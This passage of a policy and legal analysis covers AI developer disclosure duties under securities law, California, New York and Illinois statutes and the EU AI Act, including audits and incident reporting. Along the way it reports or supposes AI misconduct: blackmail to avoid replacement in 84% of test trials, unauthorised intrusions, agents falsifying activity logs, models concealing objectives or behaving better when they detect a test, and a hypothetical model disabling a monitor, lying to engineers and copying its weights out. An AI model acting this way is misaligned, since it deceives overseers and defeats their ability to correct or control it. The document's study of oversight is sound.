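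If a court struck down SB 53's publication duties as compelled speech, the ban on false statements could remain, because the act is severable. A developer could then avoid liability under the ban by publishing nothing about catastrophic risk. However, Sokhansanj notes in a commentary for LawAI that OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike xAI, have published their summaries under California's training-data law without suing.

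## Securities law and claims about AI

American securities law requires public companies to disclose serious business risks and report some kinds of incident. These rules, which Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote to protect investors, also cover AI developers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have long had to comply, and Anthropic joined them in November 2026 when it first sold shares to the public. Private companies such as OpenAI have fewer duties, but they may not deceive their investors.

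### What a public company must disclose

A company must list "risk factors", the main things that make its shares a risky investment, in its annual reports and in the prospectus it uses to sell new shares. The SEC discourages warnings that any company could give, but allows them under a separate heading.

A public company must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The report is public and describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company. The US Attorney General can delay it to protect national security or public safety.

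This rule can require a report where the state AI laws don't. Suppose a public company discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that thieves have copied its model's weights, and decides the same day that the theft is material. It must tell the public by Friday 5 March, a day before its initial report to the EU would be due. California would normally require a report only if the theft had led to an injury.

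Under the rule, the company decides whether an incident is material, though it must do so without unreasonable delay. The rule covers only incidents that threaten the company's own systems or the information on them. If OpenAI had been a public company in July 2026, its agents' intrusion into its research systems might have counted, but their attack on Hugging Face by itself would not have. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* page lists responses to a 2025 petition to rescind the rule.

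### Suing over a false statement

Investors rely mainly on two provisions. Rule 10b-5 covers false or misleading statements connected with buying or selling shares, wherever a company makes them. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers those in the registration statement for a public offering, which includes the prospectus.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Investors who traded the shares, and the SEC | Investors who can trace their shares to the registration statement |
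| Must they prove intent? | Yes, or recklessness | No, though directors and underwriters can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably |
| Must investors prove that the falsehood caused their loss? | Yes | No, but defendants can reduce damages by proving that something else did |
| Usual measure of damages | The amount by which the falsehood distorted the price | The fall from the price paid, counting no more than the offering price |

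Under both provisions the false or missing fact must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may never happen, the Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh its probability against its size. A 1% chance of an accident that would cut a company's value by $500 billion has an expected cost of $5 billion, so it could be material despite being unlikely.

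Investors also can't sue over puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In their letter to investors, Anthropic's founders call the company "a deeply values-driven organization", which is probably puffery. A claim that outside experts had tested every model before release would not be puffery, because someone could check it.

### AI-washing

Most AI cases so far concern AI-washing, in which a company exaggerates what its AI can do or how much it uses AI. SEC officials called AI-washing an immediate priority in May 2025, according to DLA Piper's *SEC emphasizes focus on “AI washing” despite perceived enforcement slowdown* (2025). *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes four of the five cases below. The fifth, Presto Automation, comes from an SEC order of January 2025.

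| Defendant | The claim | What the government alleged or found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser (2024) | AI helped it predict which companies would succeed | It did not have the AI it advertised | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company (2024) | Its AI had detected advertising fraud in a huge set of data | The company had analysed no actual data | Guilty plea; a year and a day in prison |
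| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company (2025) | Its AI took drive-through orders without human staff | Most orders needed human help, and early units used another company's AI | Order to stop; no fine |
| The founder of Nate, a shopping app (2025) | AI completed purchases "without human intervention" | The automation rate was "effectively zero", and contractors placed the orders by hand | Pleaded not guilty |

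Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, had raised more than $40 million. His prosecution was the most important of these cases in 2026 because, according to Quinn Emanuel, it is the first AI-disclosure case to move towards a trial instead of a settlement. Pretrial motions were due in September, and the court set a status conference for 5 November. In April 2026, prosecutors in New York also charged officers of a company that claimed to automate business tasks with AI, but that indictment concerns the company's finances.

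Shareholders are also suing over AI more often. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. All 15 included claims under the statute behind Rule 10b-5, and one also included a claim under Section 11. Seven concerned the development of AI and five concerned data centres.

The companies in those 15 suits lost $385 billion in market value when the news behind the claims came out, 73% of the total for all securities class actions in that period. Share prices also fall for unrelated reasons, so this is not an estimate of damages. Cornerstone Research sorts the suits by type of business and has no category for safety, so its figures don't show how many concerned dangers that companies had allegedly hidden. In a more typical suit, Apple's shareholders alleged in 2025 that the company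 had exaggerated how soon it could add advanced AI to Siri, its voice assistant.

### When a company understates a danger

The same rules apply to a company that makes its product sound safer than it is. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges over its 737 MAX. After the first of two fatal crashes, Boeing had called the aircraft "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that the company already knew of an ongoing safety problem with the flight-control software. An AI developer that called its model safe after its own tests had shown a serious danger could face a similar case.

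Such cases are rarer, probably for several reasons. Exaggerated abilities attract investors, and customers may discover the truth by using the product, whereas a hidden danger may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Companies also tend to describe safety in general terms, which courts may dismiss as puffery.

A warning can itself mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook on this basis. Facebook had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm the business, but the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data.

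The federal appeals court in New York was more lenient in May 2026. In *Smith v. The Gap*, as described by Cornerstone Research, investors complained that the clothing company had warned that it might misjudge demand without revealing that it already had. The court answered that retailers misjudge demand all the time, so no reasonable investor would have assumed that Gap had avoided doing so. It distinguished such everyday risks from "event-driven" ones. An AI agent breaking into another company's computers more easily counts as event-driven, but if such break-ins become common, developers could argue that investors already expect them.

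### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that its most capable models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "are incomplete" and attackers have got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The prospectus mostly covers what these dangers could cost the company, whereas Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, explains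 what the company will do about them.

In its framework, Anthropic treats the automation of AI research as a danger that can call for extra outside review. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), building AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan in the prospectus, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. These positions are compatible, but an investor who read only the framework might not realise how heavily the company depends on a capability it also considers dangerous.

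Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reported, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more login details, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. Because Anthropic reports these events as facts, investors would struggle to argue that it had presented them as hypothetical.

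The prospectus also acknowledges that Anthropic's models have behaved in ways resembling blackmail. The company's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes this behaviour much more precisely. In one test, the model read fictional emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of trials, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Investors could judge the behaviour better from the system card, but they would have to know to look for it.

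Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). System cards depend on those measurements, so a reassuring result in a future card may deserve less confidence than the same result today.

In its prospectus, Anthropic presents new rules mainly as a business risk, warning that an accident at any AI company could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic. In its framework, by contrast, it recommends safety measures for the whole industry. These positions are compatible, since a company can want stricter rules and still warn investors that they would be expensive.

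Mills called the filing unusually candid, but Mowshowitz thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. It is candid by the standards of other companies but more guarded than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The passages that ABC News quotes attribute such concerns to people inside and outside the company and give no probability. Investors would find it hard to sue over this difference, because Amodei's estimate was already public and they could take it into account.

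### Who could sue Anthropic

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had known of a fifth and more serious break-in and left it out of the final prospectus. Investors who bought shares in the offering could sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares under Section 11. They would have to show that the break-in was material and that leaving it out made the prospectus misleading, but not that anyone meant to deceive them.

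The damages could be very large. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If the price had fallen to $60 by the time investors sued, the loss would be:

($83 − $60) × 980 million = about $22.5 billion

On those numbers, these investors could recover at most that amount, and less if Anthropic proved that other news had caused part of the fall. SB 53 caps the penalty for a false statement at $1 million per violation.

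Investors who still hold shares bought at $83 have no loss to claim for now, because the shares were trading about 45% above that price on 4 December, according to Fortune. Tracing shares to the offering will become harder once employees and early investors start selling shares that were not part of it, because a later buyer may be unable to prove which kind they own. In March 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Barclays because investors could not trace their securities to the disputed registration statement.

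Later buyers could use Rule 10b-5 instead, but they would have to prove intent or recklessness and show that the omission caused their loss. To sue as a class, they would also need a sound way to calculate damages for the whole group. In July 2026 another appeals court reversed an order letting Boeing's investors sue as a class, because the investors had not explained how they would measure the effect on the share price. The SEC could bring its own case without proving that any investor lost money.

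Axios reported on 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. An investor might argue that the prospectus should have disclosed this. But the investor would have to show that Anthropic knew the relevant facts when the registration statement took effect, and that its warnings about models advancing faster than safeguards did not already cover them.

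Anthropic's framework is long, but its flexibility may limit how much it helps plaintiffs. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the framework's fundamental design principle, and investors can more easily prove that a company broke a firm promise. Anthropic has still warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

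### Whether AI risk factors are informative

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many companies gave only generic warnings or said little about how they were reducing the risks.

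Specific warnings appear to be more useful. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how often companies' risk factors gave details such as names, dates and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more of these details, which suggests that investors learned something from them. The study predates the AI boom, but its measure helps explain why the paragraph on Anthropic's four break-ins is more informative than pages of warnings that AI might cause harm.

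Securities law gives companies only a weak reason to be specific. A long list of general warnings helps a company argue that it told investors about whatever later went wrong. Leaving out a known incident is riskier, particularly in the Ninth Circuit. Companies therefore have more reason to disclose known incidents than to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

### Harm that the share price leaves out

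Investors can enforce these duties themselves, and the possible damages are large enough to worry even the biggest developers. But the duties cover a danger to the public only insofar as it could also hurt investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that the prospectus accounts for AI's possible harm to shareholders but not to everyone else. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, in which workers lose skills because they leave tasks to a machine. Chakravorti runs a register of such harms, so he has an interest in the comparison, but anyone can check it against the filing.

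Even a harm that bankrupts a company may be much larger than its shareholders' loss. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $1 trillion, and other people would bear the rest. Insurance might not cover the difference. Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

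The people harmed would have no claim under securities law unless they had also traded the shares. Anthropic's legal form does not change this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. Shareholders also can't easily vote to change it, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote and a separate trust elects most of the board.

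Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering the harms to outsiders. It would describe who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Investors could sue over a material falsehood in it, even if Anthropic published it voluntarily.

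## Checking whether disclosures are true

A ban on false safety statements deters a company only if somebody can find out that a statement is false. Suppose a developer states in its transparency report that outside experts tested its new model's biological safeguards and that the remaining risk of a catastrophe is low. Someone checking the report could ask whether it contains everything the law requires, whether the experts ran the tests, or whether the risk is low.

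| Question | What the checker needs | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the document complete? | The published text, plus internal records to find any assessment the company left out | Anyone, for the published text |
| Did the company do what it says? | Contracts, test logs, internal messages and interviews with staff | Prosecutors with subpoenas; auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| Is the safety conclusion right? | The model itself, ideally also without its safeguards, and details of its training | The company, testers it invites and, in the EU, the AI Office |

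The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-6 Astra shows the limits of checking disclosures from published text. The group could see that the system card had no section on loss of control, but it could not tell whether OpenAI had assessed that risk and omitted the result.

Judging a safety conclusion is hard even with full access, because testers can easily miss rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester who runs 1,000 ordinary conversations has about a 90% chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) of seeing no failures. Across 100 million conversations a day, the same model would fail 10,000 times. Testers can improve their odds by deliberately trying to provoke failures, but then the result depends on their skill.

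### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires an independent audit of developers' safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does, according to Dunne. The Illinois General Assembly set these rules:

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Every large frontier developer |
| When | Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after the company first qualifies, if that is later |
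| What the auditor checks | Compliance with Section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal use, redactions and false statements |
| Standard for the work | "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Auditor's skills | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety |
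| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| Contents of the report | Whether the company substantially complied; material deviations, with reasons and recommendations; internal controls; the auditors' names, methods and conflicts of interest |
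| Publication | Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the copy to the state |
| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The act requires a developer to hire an auditor each year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer that hired its first auditor in late 2028 might not publish anything until well into 2029.

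Section 10 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to compare the company's conduct with its promises. Suppose a company promises in its framework to release a model only if fewer than 5% of attempts to get around its safeguards succeed. If the logs show 4%, the company has complied, even if 5% is dangerously high or the test was too easy. The act guarantees access to "materials", a term that clearly covers the logs but may not cover the model, so the auditor might not be able to repeat the test.

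The ban on false statements brings the auditor somewhat closer to checking whether disclosures are true. If a company has said that its model poses little catastrophic risk, an auditor would almost certainly have to look at the evidence behind that statement to confirm that it wasn't misleading. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a cautious auditor might stop after finding some credible evidence.

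The audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is in Section 15. An auditor would check whether the company had followed the incident procedures in its framework, but would not have to check whether it reported incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The auditor will also see more than the state does. Officials can request the report, but the act lets the company give them a redacted copy. The Attorney General would probably need to open an investigation to read the full text, so for most audits no official will be able to compare the auditor's conclusions with the evidence. The company must keep an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, which preserves it for a later investigation.

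### California's laws on auditors

California has no such requirement, and the California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 notes that legislators removed planned audits that would have started in 2030. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires an audit.

The first law creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set out how to apply, what criteria it will use, and when it may suspend or end a designation. The deadline applies only to these rules, so the first designations may come later. The agency must consider applicants' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. An organisation may charge the assessed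 company market rates but may not tie its fee to the result.

Designated organisations must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to report what they found at any company. The law also states that developers don't have to hire a designated organisation.

A developer might hire an auditor anyway to help it in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI model, an audit under the standards identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the bill would have presumed certified developers were not liable unless the injured person rebutted that presumption. This would have given companies strong reasons to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier.

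AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of the internal controls that an AI developer needs in order to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also regulates how they work:

- They may not audit their own work, such as a control they designed for the client.
- They may not assign somebody who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months.
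- Their reports must list gaps in the evidence or access they had.
- They must keep their records for at least ten years.
- They may not punish employees who report misconduct by the audit firm.

Anyone can report a registered auditor to the state, which can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. But registration mostly involves supplying information, and by law it is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the rules by following their profession's standards. This should help accounting firms enter the field quickly, though they will still need people who understand frontier models.

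California may go further. A state report recommended in November 2026 compulsory safety testing and verification by independent bodies throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to pass a new law to impose these requirements.

### The AI Office's powers

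The EU's AI Office can test a model whether or not its provider agrees. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents a provider has drawn up under the Act and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

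To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A provider that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that gives the Commission misleading information.

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell how the office has used them, because neither article requires the Commission to announce a request or an evaluation, and secrecy rules cover much of what it learns. A company that has written a Model Report must therefore allow for the possibility that officials will test its claims, even if the public never hears about it.

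### What outside checks have found

METR's review of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face used the agents' internal records to go beyond the account OpenAI had already published. The investigators could estimate how many agents took part, what they were trying to achieve and how often they had falsified their activity logs, details that no outsider could have learned from a system card.

The same review shows how much an investigator may depend on the company. OpenAI set the period that METR could examine. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI supplied the computing credits, and that the investigators used an AI model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A model might misread a related model's records in ways that another company's model would not. Repeating part of the analysis with a competitor's model would make the findings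 easier to trust, though none of this shows that METR got anything wrong.

Other outside reviews have examined a company's argument that its models are safe. In August 2025 METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developers' work, and concluded that this was unlikely. METR relied on its own tests and on OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained the model. METR could not independently confirm all of these assurances, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account.

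Two months later, METR reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disagreed with parts of the argument. Such a review is more useful than a simple pass because readers learn which steps in the reasoning an expert doubts.

By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was never able to properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. In all these cases the company chose to give outsiders access, so the cases are poor evidence of what a checker would find at a company that didn't want one.

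### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

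Illinois has adopted little of this. Its ban on financial interests clearly stops an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it may not stop the auditor from also selling the developer safety advice. The developer can change auditors every year, and nobody regularly inspects the auditors' work.

A stronger remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, tested this on factories in Gujarat, India. For some factories, they assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions. Illinois could copy the first two steps fairly easily, because it already charges large developers for the cost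 of running the act. Rechecking would be harder, because repeating an AI audit might take weeks, while a second team can measure a chimney's smoke in an afternoon.

### What the auditor may see

The Illinois act lets a developer restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on its premises. These precautions are sensible when auditors handle model weights or instructions for making a pathogen, but a company could also use them to slow an auditor who asks awkward questions.

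Anthropic proposed a different arrangement for federal law in June 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an independent evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and receive reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would then publish a review covering the quality of the company's reasoning, whether the redactions were justified, and any disagreement about the level of risk. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the company freely, including its conduct during the review. Anthropic already promises outside reviews under its own policy, so the rule would probably burden it less than a competitor. The proposal still addresses the main weaknesses of the METR and AISI reviews.

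Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and investors treat that as a warning. California's AB 1405 comes close to this rule by requiring auditors to list the gaps in their access. The Illinois act requires auditors to describe what they reviewed, but not what the company refused to show them.

### Too few auditors

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed AB 1405 in 2025 partly because it thought AI auditing was immature, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that the field lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. AB 1405 now supplies rules of conduct for California. The other two complaints still apply, and Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Until standards are settled, auditors can at least explain their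 methods in enough detail for others to criticise them, as a federal agency recommended in 2024.

The shortage matters less for frontier developers than for AI companies in general, because only a few companies are large enough to need an Illinois audit and a handful of competent teams could do the work. But developers want to hire the same people. One person who wrote or advised on Singer and colleagues' guide now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at Cal OES.

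An auditor who hopes for a job at the audited company may go easy on it. An early draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit. Sarbanes-Oxley protects auditors' independence with a similar one-year rule for some senior finance jobs. The final version of AB 1405 bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job at the company only while they are working on the audit. The longer ban would have protected independence better, but it might also have kept good researchers out of auditing.

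### Results that go out of date

At OpenAI's recent pace of one major model every eight weeks, a yearly audit would cover six or seven models, and the company might have replaced all of them by the time the report appeared. Findings about conduct stay relevant longer than test results. A score on a hacking test applies only to the version tested, but if an auditor discovers that staff routinely skipped a required review, that finding is relevant to the next model too.

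Financial auditors combine a full yearly audit with lighter reviews of a public company's quarterly accounts. An AI auditor could similarly check each major release briefly and examine the developer's controls once a year. California's November report recommends continuous verification, which would go further but require many more qualified people.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model's output mentioned a suspected test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated evaluation. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good results came partly from recognising the test.

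A model may detect a test even when the company's staff don't expect one, so surprise visits like those financial auditors make to count a company's stock may not be enough. Car emissions testing is a closer parallel. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and pollute less during them, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Evaluators can similarly build tests from real tasks or study records of how the model behaves with customers. They can also repeat Anthropic's experiment, but that requires access to the model's internal workings, which the Illinois act doesn't clearly give them. None of these methods can prove that a model didn't detect a test.

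### Reports from employees

An employee may know that a disclosure is false without any audit. Suppose a transparency report describes two weeks of outside testing, but an engineer at the company knows it lasted two days. Under SB 53 and California's general labour law, any employee with reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act can report it to the authorities, and the company may not retaliate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that these protections cover reports of false statements, breaches of a framework and failures to report an incident. The engineer could tell the Attorney General which test logs to demand.

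Large developers must also run an internal channel where safety staff can report concerns anonymously, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter. A director who has read such a report would find it harder to claim later that the company made a false statement in good faith.

The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for a false statement. Employees can also sue for damages, which is likely to worry a developer more. But the protection does not cover contractors or outside evaluators, who often do the safety testing. If an outside firm ran the two-day test, the evaluators could lose the developer's business for reporting the lie, and they would have no remedy under SB 53.

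## How regulators use the reports

Officials can use an incident report to stop a continuing danger, warn other companies, penalise the developer or improve the rules. The three state acts set out in detail when a developer must file a report but contain much less about what officials do next. The EU's AI Office has wider powers than state officials at almost every step.

Suppose a developer finds in March 2027 that a model it sells and uses in-house has been switching off a monitoring tool, telling engineers that the tool was running, and copying its own weights to an outside server. Several competitors rely on the same tool. The developer concludes that the behaviour meets the states' deception test and that the copying is a serious cybersecurity breach under the Commission's guidelines, so it reports to all four authorities.

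| Step | Cal OES | New York's office | Illinois agency | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the report | Must | Must | Must, as must the Attorney General | No express duty |
| Demand more information | No power under SB 53 | Could give itself this power by regulation | No power under the act | May, to check compliance |
| Warn other developers | No clear route | No clear route | No clear route | May, within secrecy rules |
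| Test the model | No power | No power | No power | May |
| Penalise the developer | No; the Attorney General must sue | Only over registration and fees | Only over registration and fees | The Commission may fine it |
| Require safeguards or a recall | No power | No power | No power | The Commission may |
| Report on lessons | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Yearly, the first by 1 January 2029 | No duty to summarise incidents |

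### Review and follow-up

None of the state acts defines a review or sets a deadline for one, so an official could comply by reading a report and doing nothing more. All three let officials leave reports from the public unread. Singer and colleagues list triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, among the choices California still has to make. Under a sensible system, officials would check whether the danger is continuing and whether other companies share it. In the example, the "short and plain statement" on the form might not name the monitoring tool, so officials might not realise that competitors were exposed.

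Cal OES could ask the developer which tool was involved, but it can't require an answer, so LawAI wants it to have investigative powers. California's Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but Cal OES decides whether to send the report to the Attorney General's office. New York's office must at least consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives reports directly.

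After the initial report, the Code requires the provider to send the AI Office regular updates and a final analysis of the cause. If these were not enough, the Commission could demand information or test the model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it could then require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a provider's commitments binding and close the matter.

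No state agency could order the developer to stop using the model. In November 2026, the Governor of California released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and would expand incident reporting.

### Warning other developers

The most urgent task in the example is to tell competitors that a model can switch off the tool. SB 53 does not clearly provide for this. Its list of permitted recipients, as published by Counsel Stack, includes only state bodies and the federal government. Before sending them a report, Cal OES and the Attorney General must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Cal OES could perhaps write its own general warning, since the act doesn't expressly forbid it, but a cautious official would have no provision to rely on.

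Another law offers a partial solution. Cal OES receives the reports through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which that law requires to warn government agencies and "nongovernmental partners" of cyberattacks. The requirement might cover a model that copies its own weights out of the developer's systems, but it would not cover one that helps a terrorist make a toxin.

By 1 January 2027 the centre must also write a playbook for sharing information about AI threats. The playbook must require companies that supply AI services to the state to report known threats and weaknesses in those services, and it may let other companies share information voluntarily. Only approved state employees and contractors may receive the cyber threat information that companies share under the playbook, so a competitor with no state contract would be unlikely to get a warning this way.

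Cal OES could send the report to the federal government, where CAISI, which already works with the main developers, might pass on a warning. The companies can also warn one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the arrangement is voluntary and does not cover every developer.

### Sharing between governments

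Illinois has the same list of recipients as California. New York's office has more freedom, and it can share summaries of internal use as well as incident reports. According to IRMI, the office may consider factors such as the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need for coordination.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement with those regulators that adequately protects confidentiality. No such arrangement with California, New York or Illinois appears to have been announced. An arrangement with California might also work in only one direction, because SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the permitted recipients of reports. Even if the AI Office sent Cal OES a detailed analysis of the monitoring failure, Cal OES would have no clear authority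 to send its own report to Brussels.

### Staff and money

Late in the legislative process, California's legislature changed the recipient of incident reports from the state's Department of Justice to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) still included the Department of Justice's estimate that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to review reports, investigate and enforce the law. It did not include Cal OES's costs because the amendments came too late.

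The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's funding requests for 2026–27, which were not final appropriations. Cal OES would get two positions and $618,000 a year to set up channels for incident reports and summaries of internal use. The Department of Justice would still get eight positions and $2.2 million, falling to $2.1 million in later years.

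Two officials could probably handle a few short reports, but not many investigations. METR's narrow inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in took three people six days, or 18 working days. Two officials who each work about 220 days a year could complete roughly 24 such inquiries annually if they did nothing else. California alleges that OpenAI alone acknowledged more than 80 losses of control, so widening the reporting duty without adding staff could overwhelm the office.

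California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have created a specialist regulator, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee compliance. Cal OES has experience coordinating emergency responses, but much less experience working out why a model deceived its developer. It can draw on federal experts for that if they are available.

New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their acts, which should make it easier for the states' agencies to pay for specialists. New York's Department of Financial Services also has relevant experience, because banks and insurers have had to report cybersecurity incidents to it within 72 hours since 2017. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission, but their work also included research and support for European AI companies.

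### What the authorities have published

Developers and the public can report incidents through Cal OES's portal, which is linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Neither Cal OES nor the AI Office has published the number of incident reports it has received. OpenAI sent the AI Office at least two, on the Hugging Face break-in and the German wiki. New York and Illinois have no reports yet because their reporting duties begin in January 2027.

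California's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027, but SB 53 doesn't make clear whether Cal OES must finish it by that day or during that year. Cal OES must send the summary to the legislature and the governor. SB 53 doesn't expressly require the agency to publish it, but Cal OES posts many of its *Reports to the Legislature* online, so the summary will probably be public. The Attorney General must produce a similar summary of whistleblowers' reports.

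The first summary may cover few or no incidents, since most of California's categories require a death or injury. Even so, Cal OES could state how many reports it received, how long it took to review them and how many it passed to other agencies. These figures would show whether anyone was acting on the reports, and they would not identify any company.

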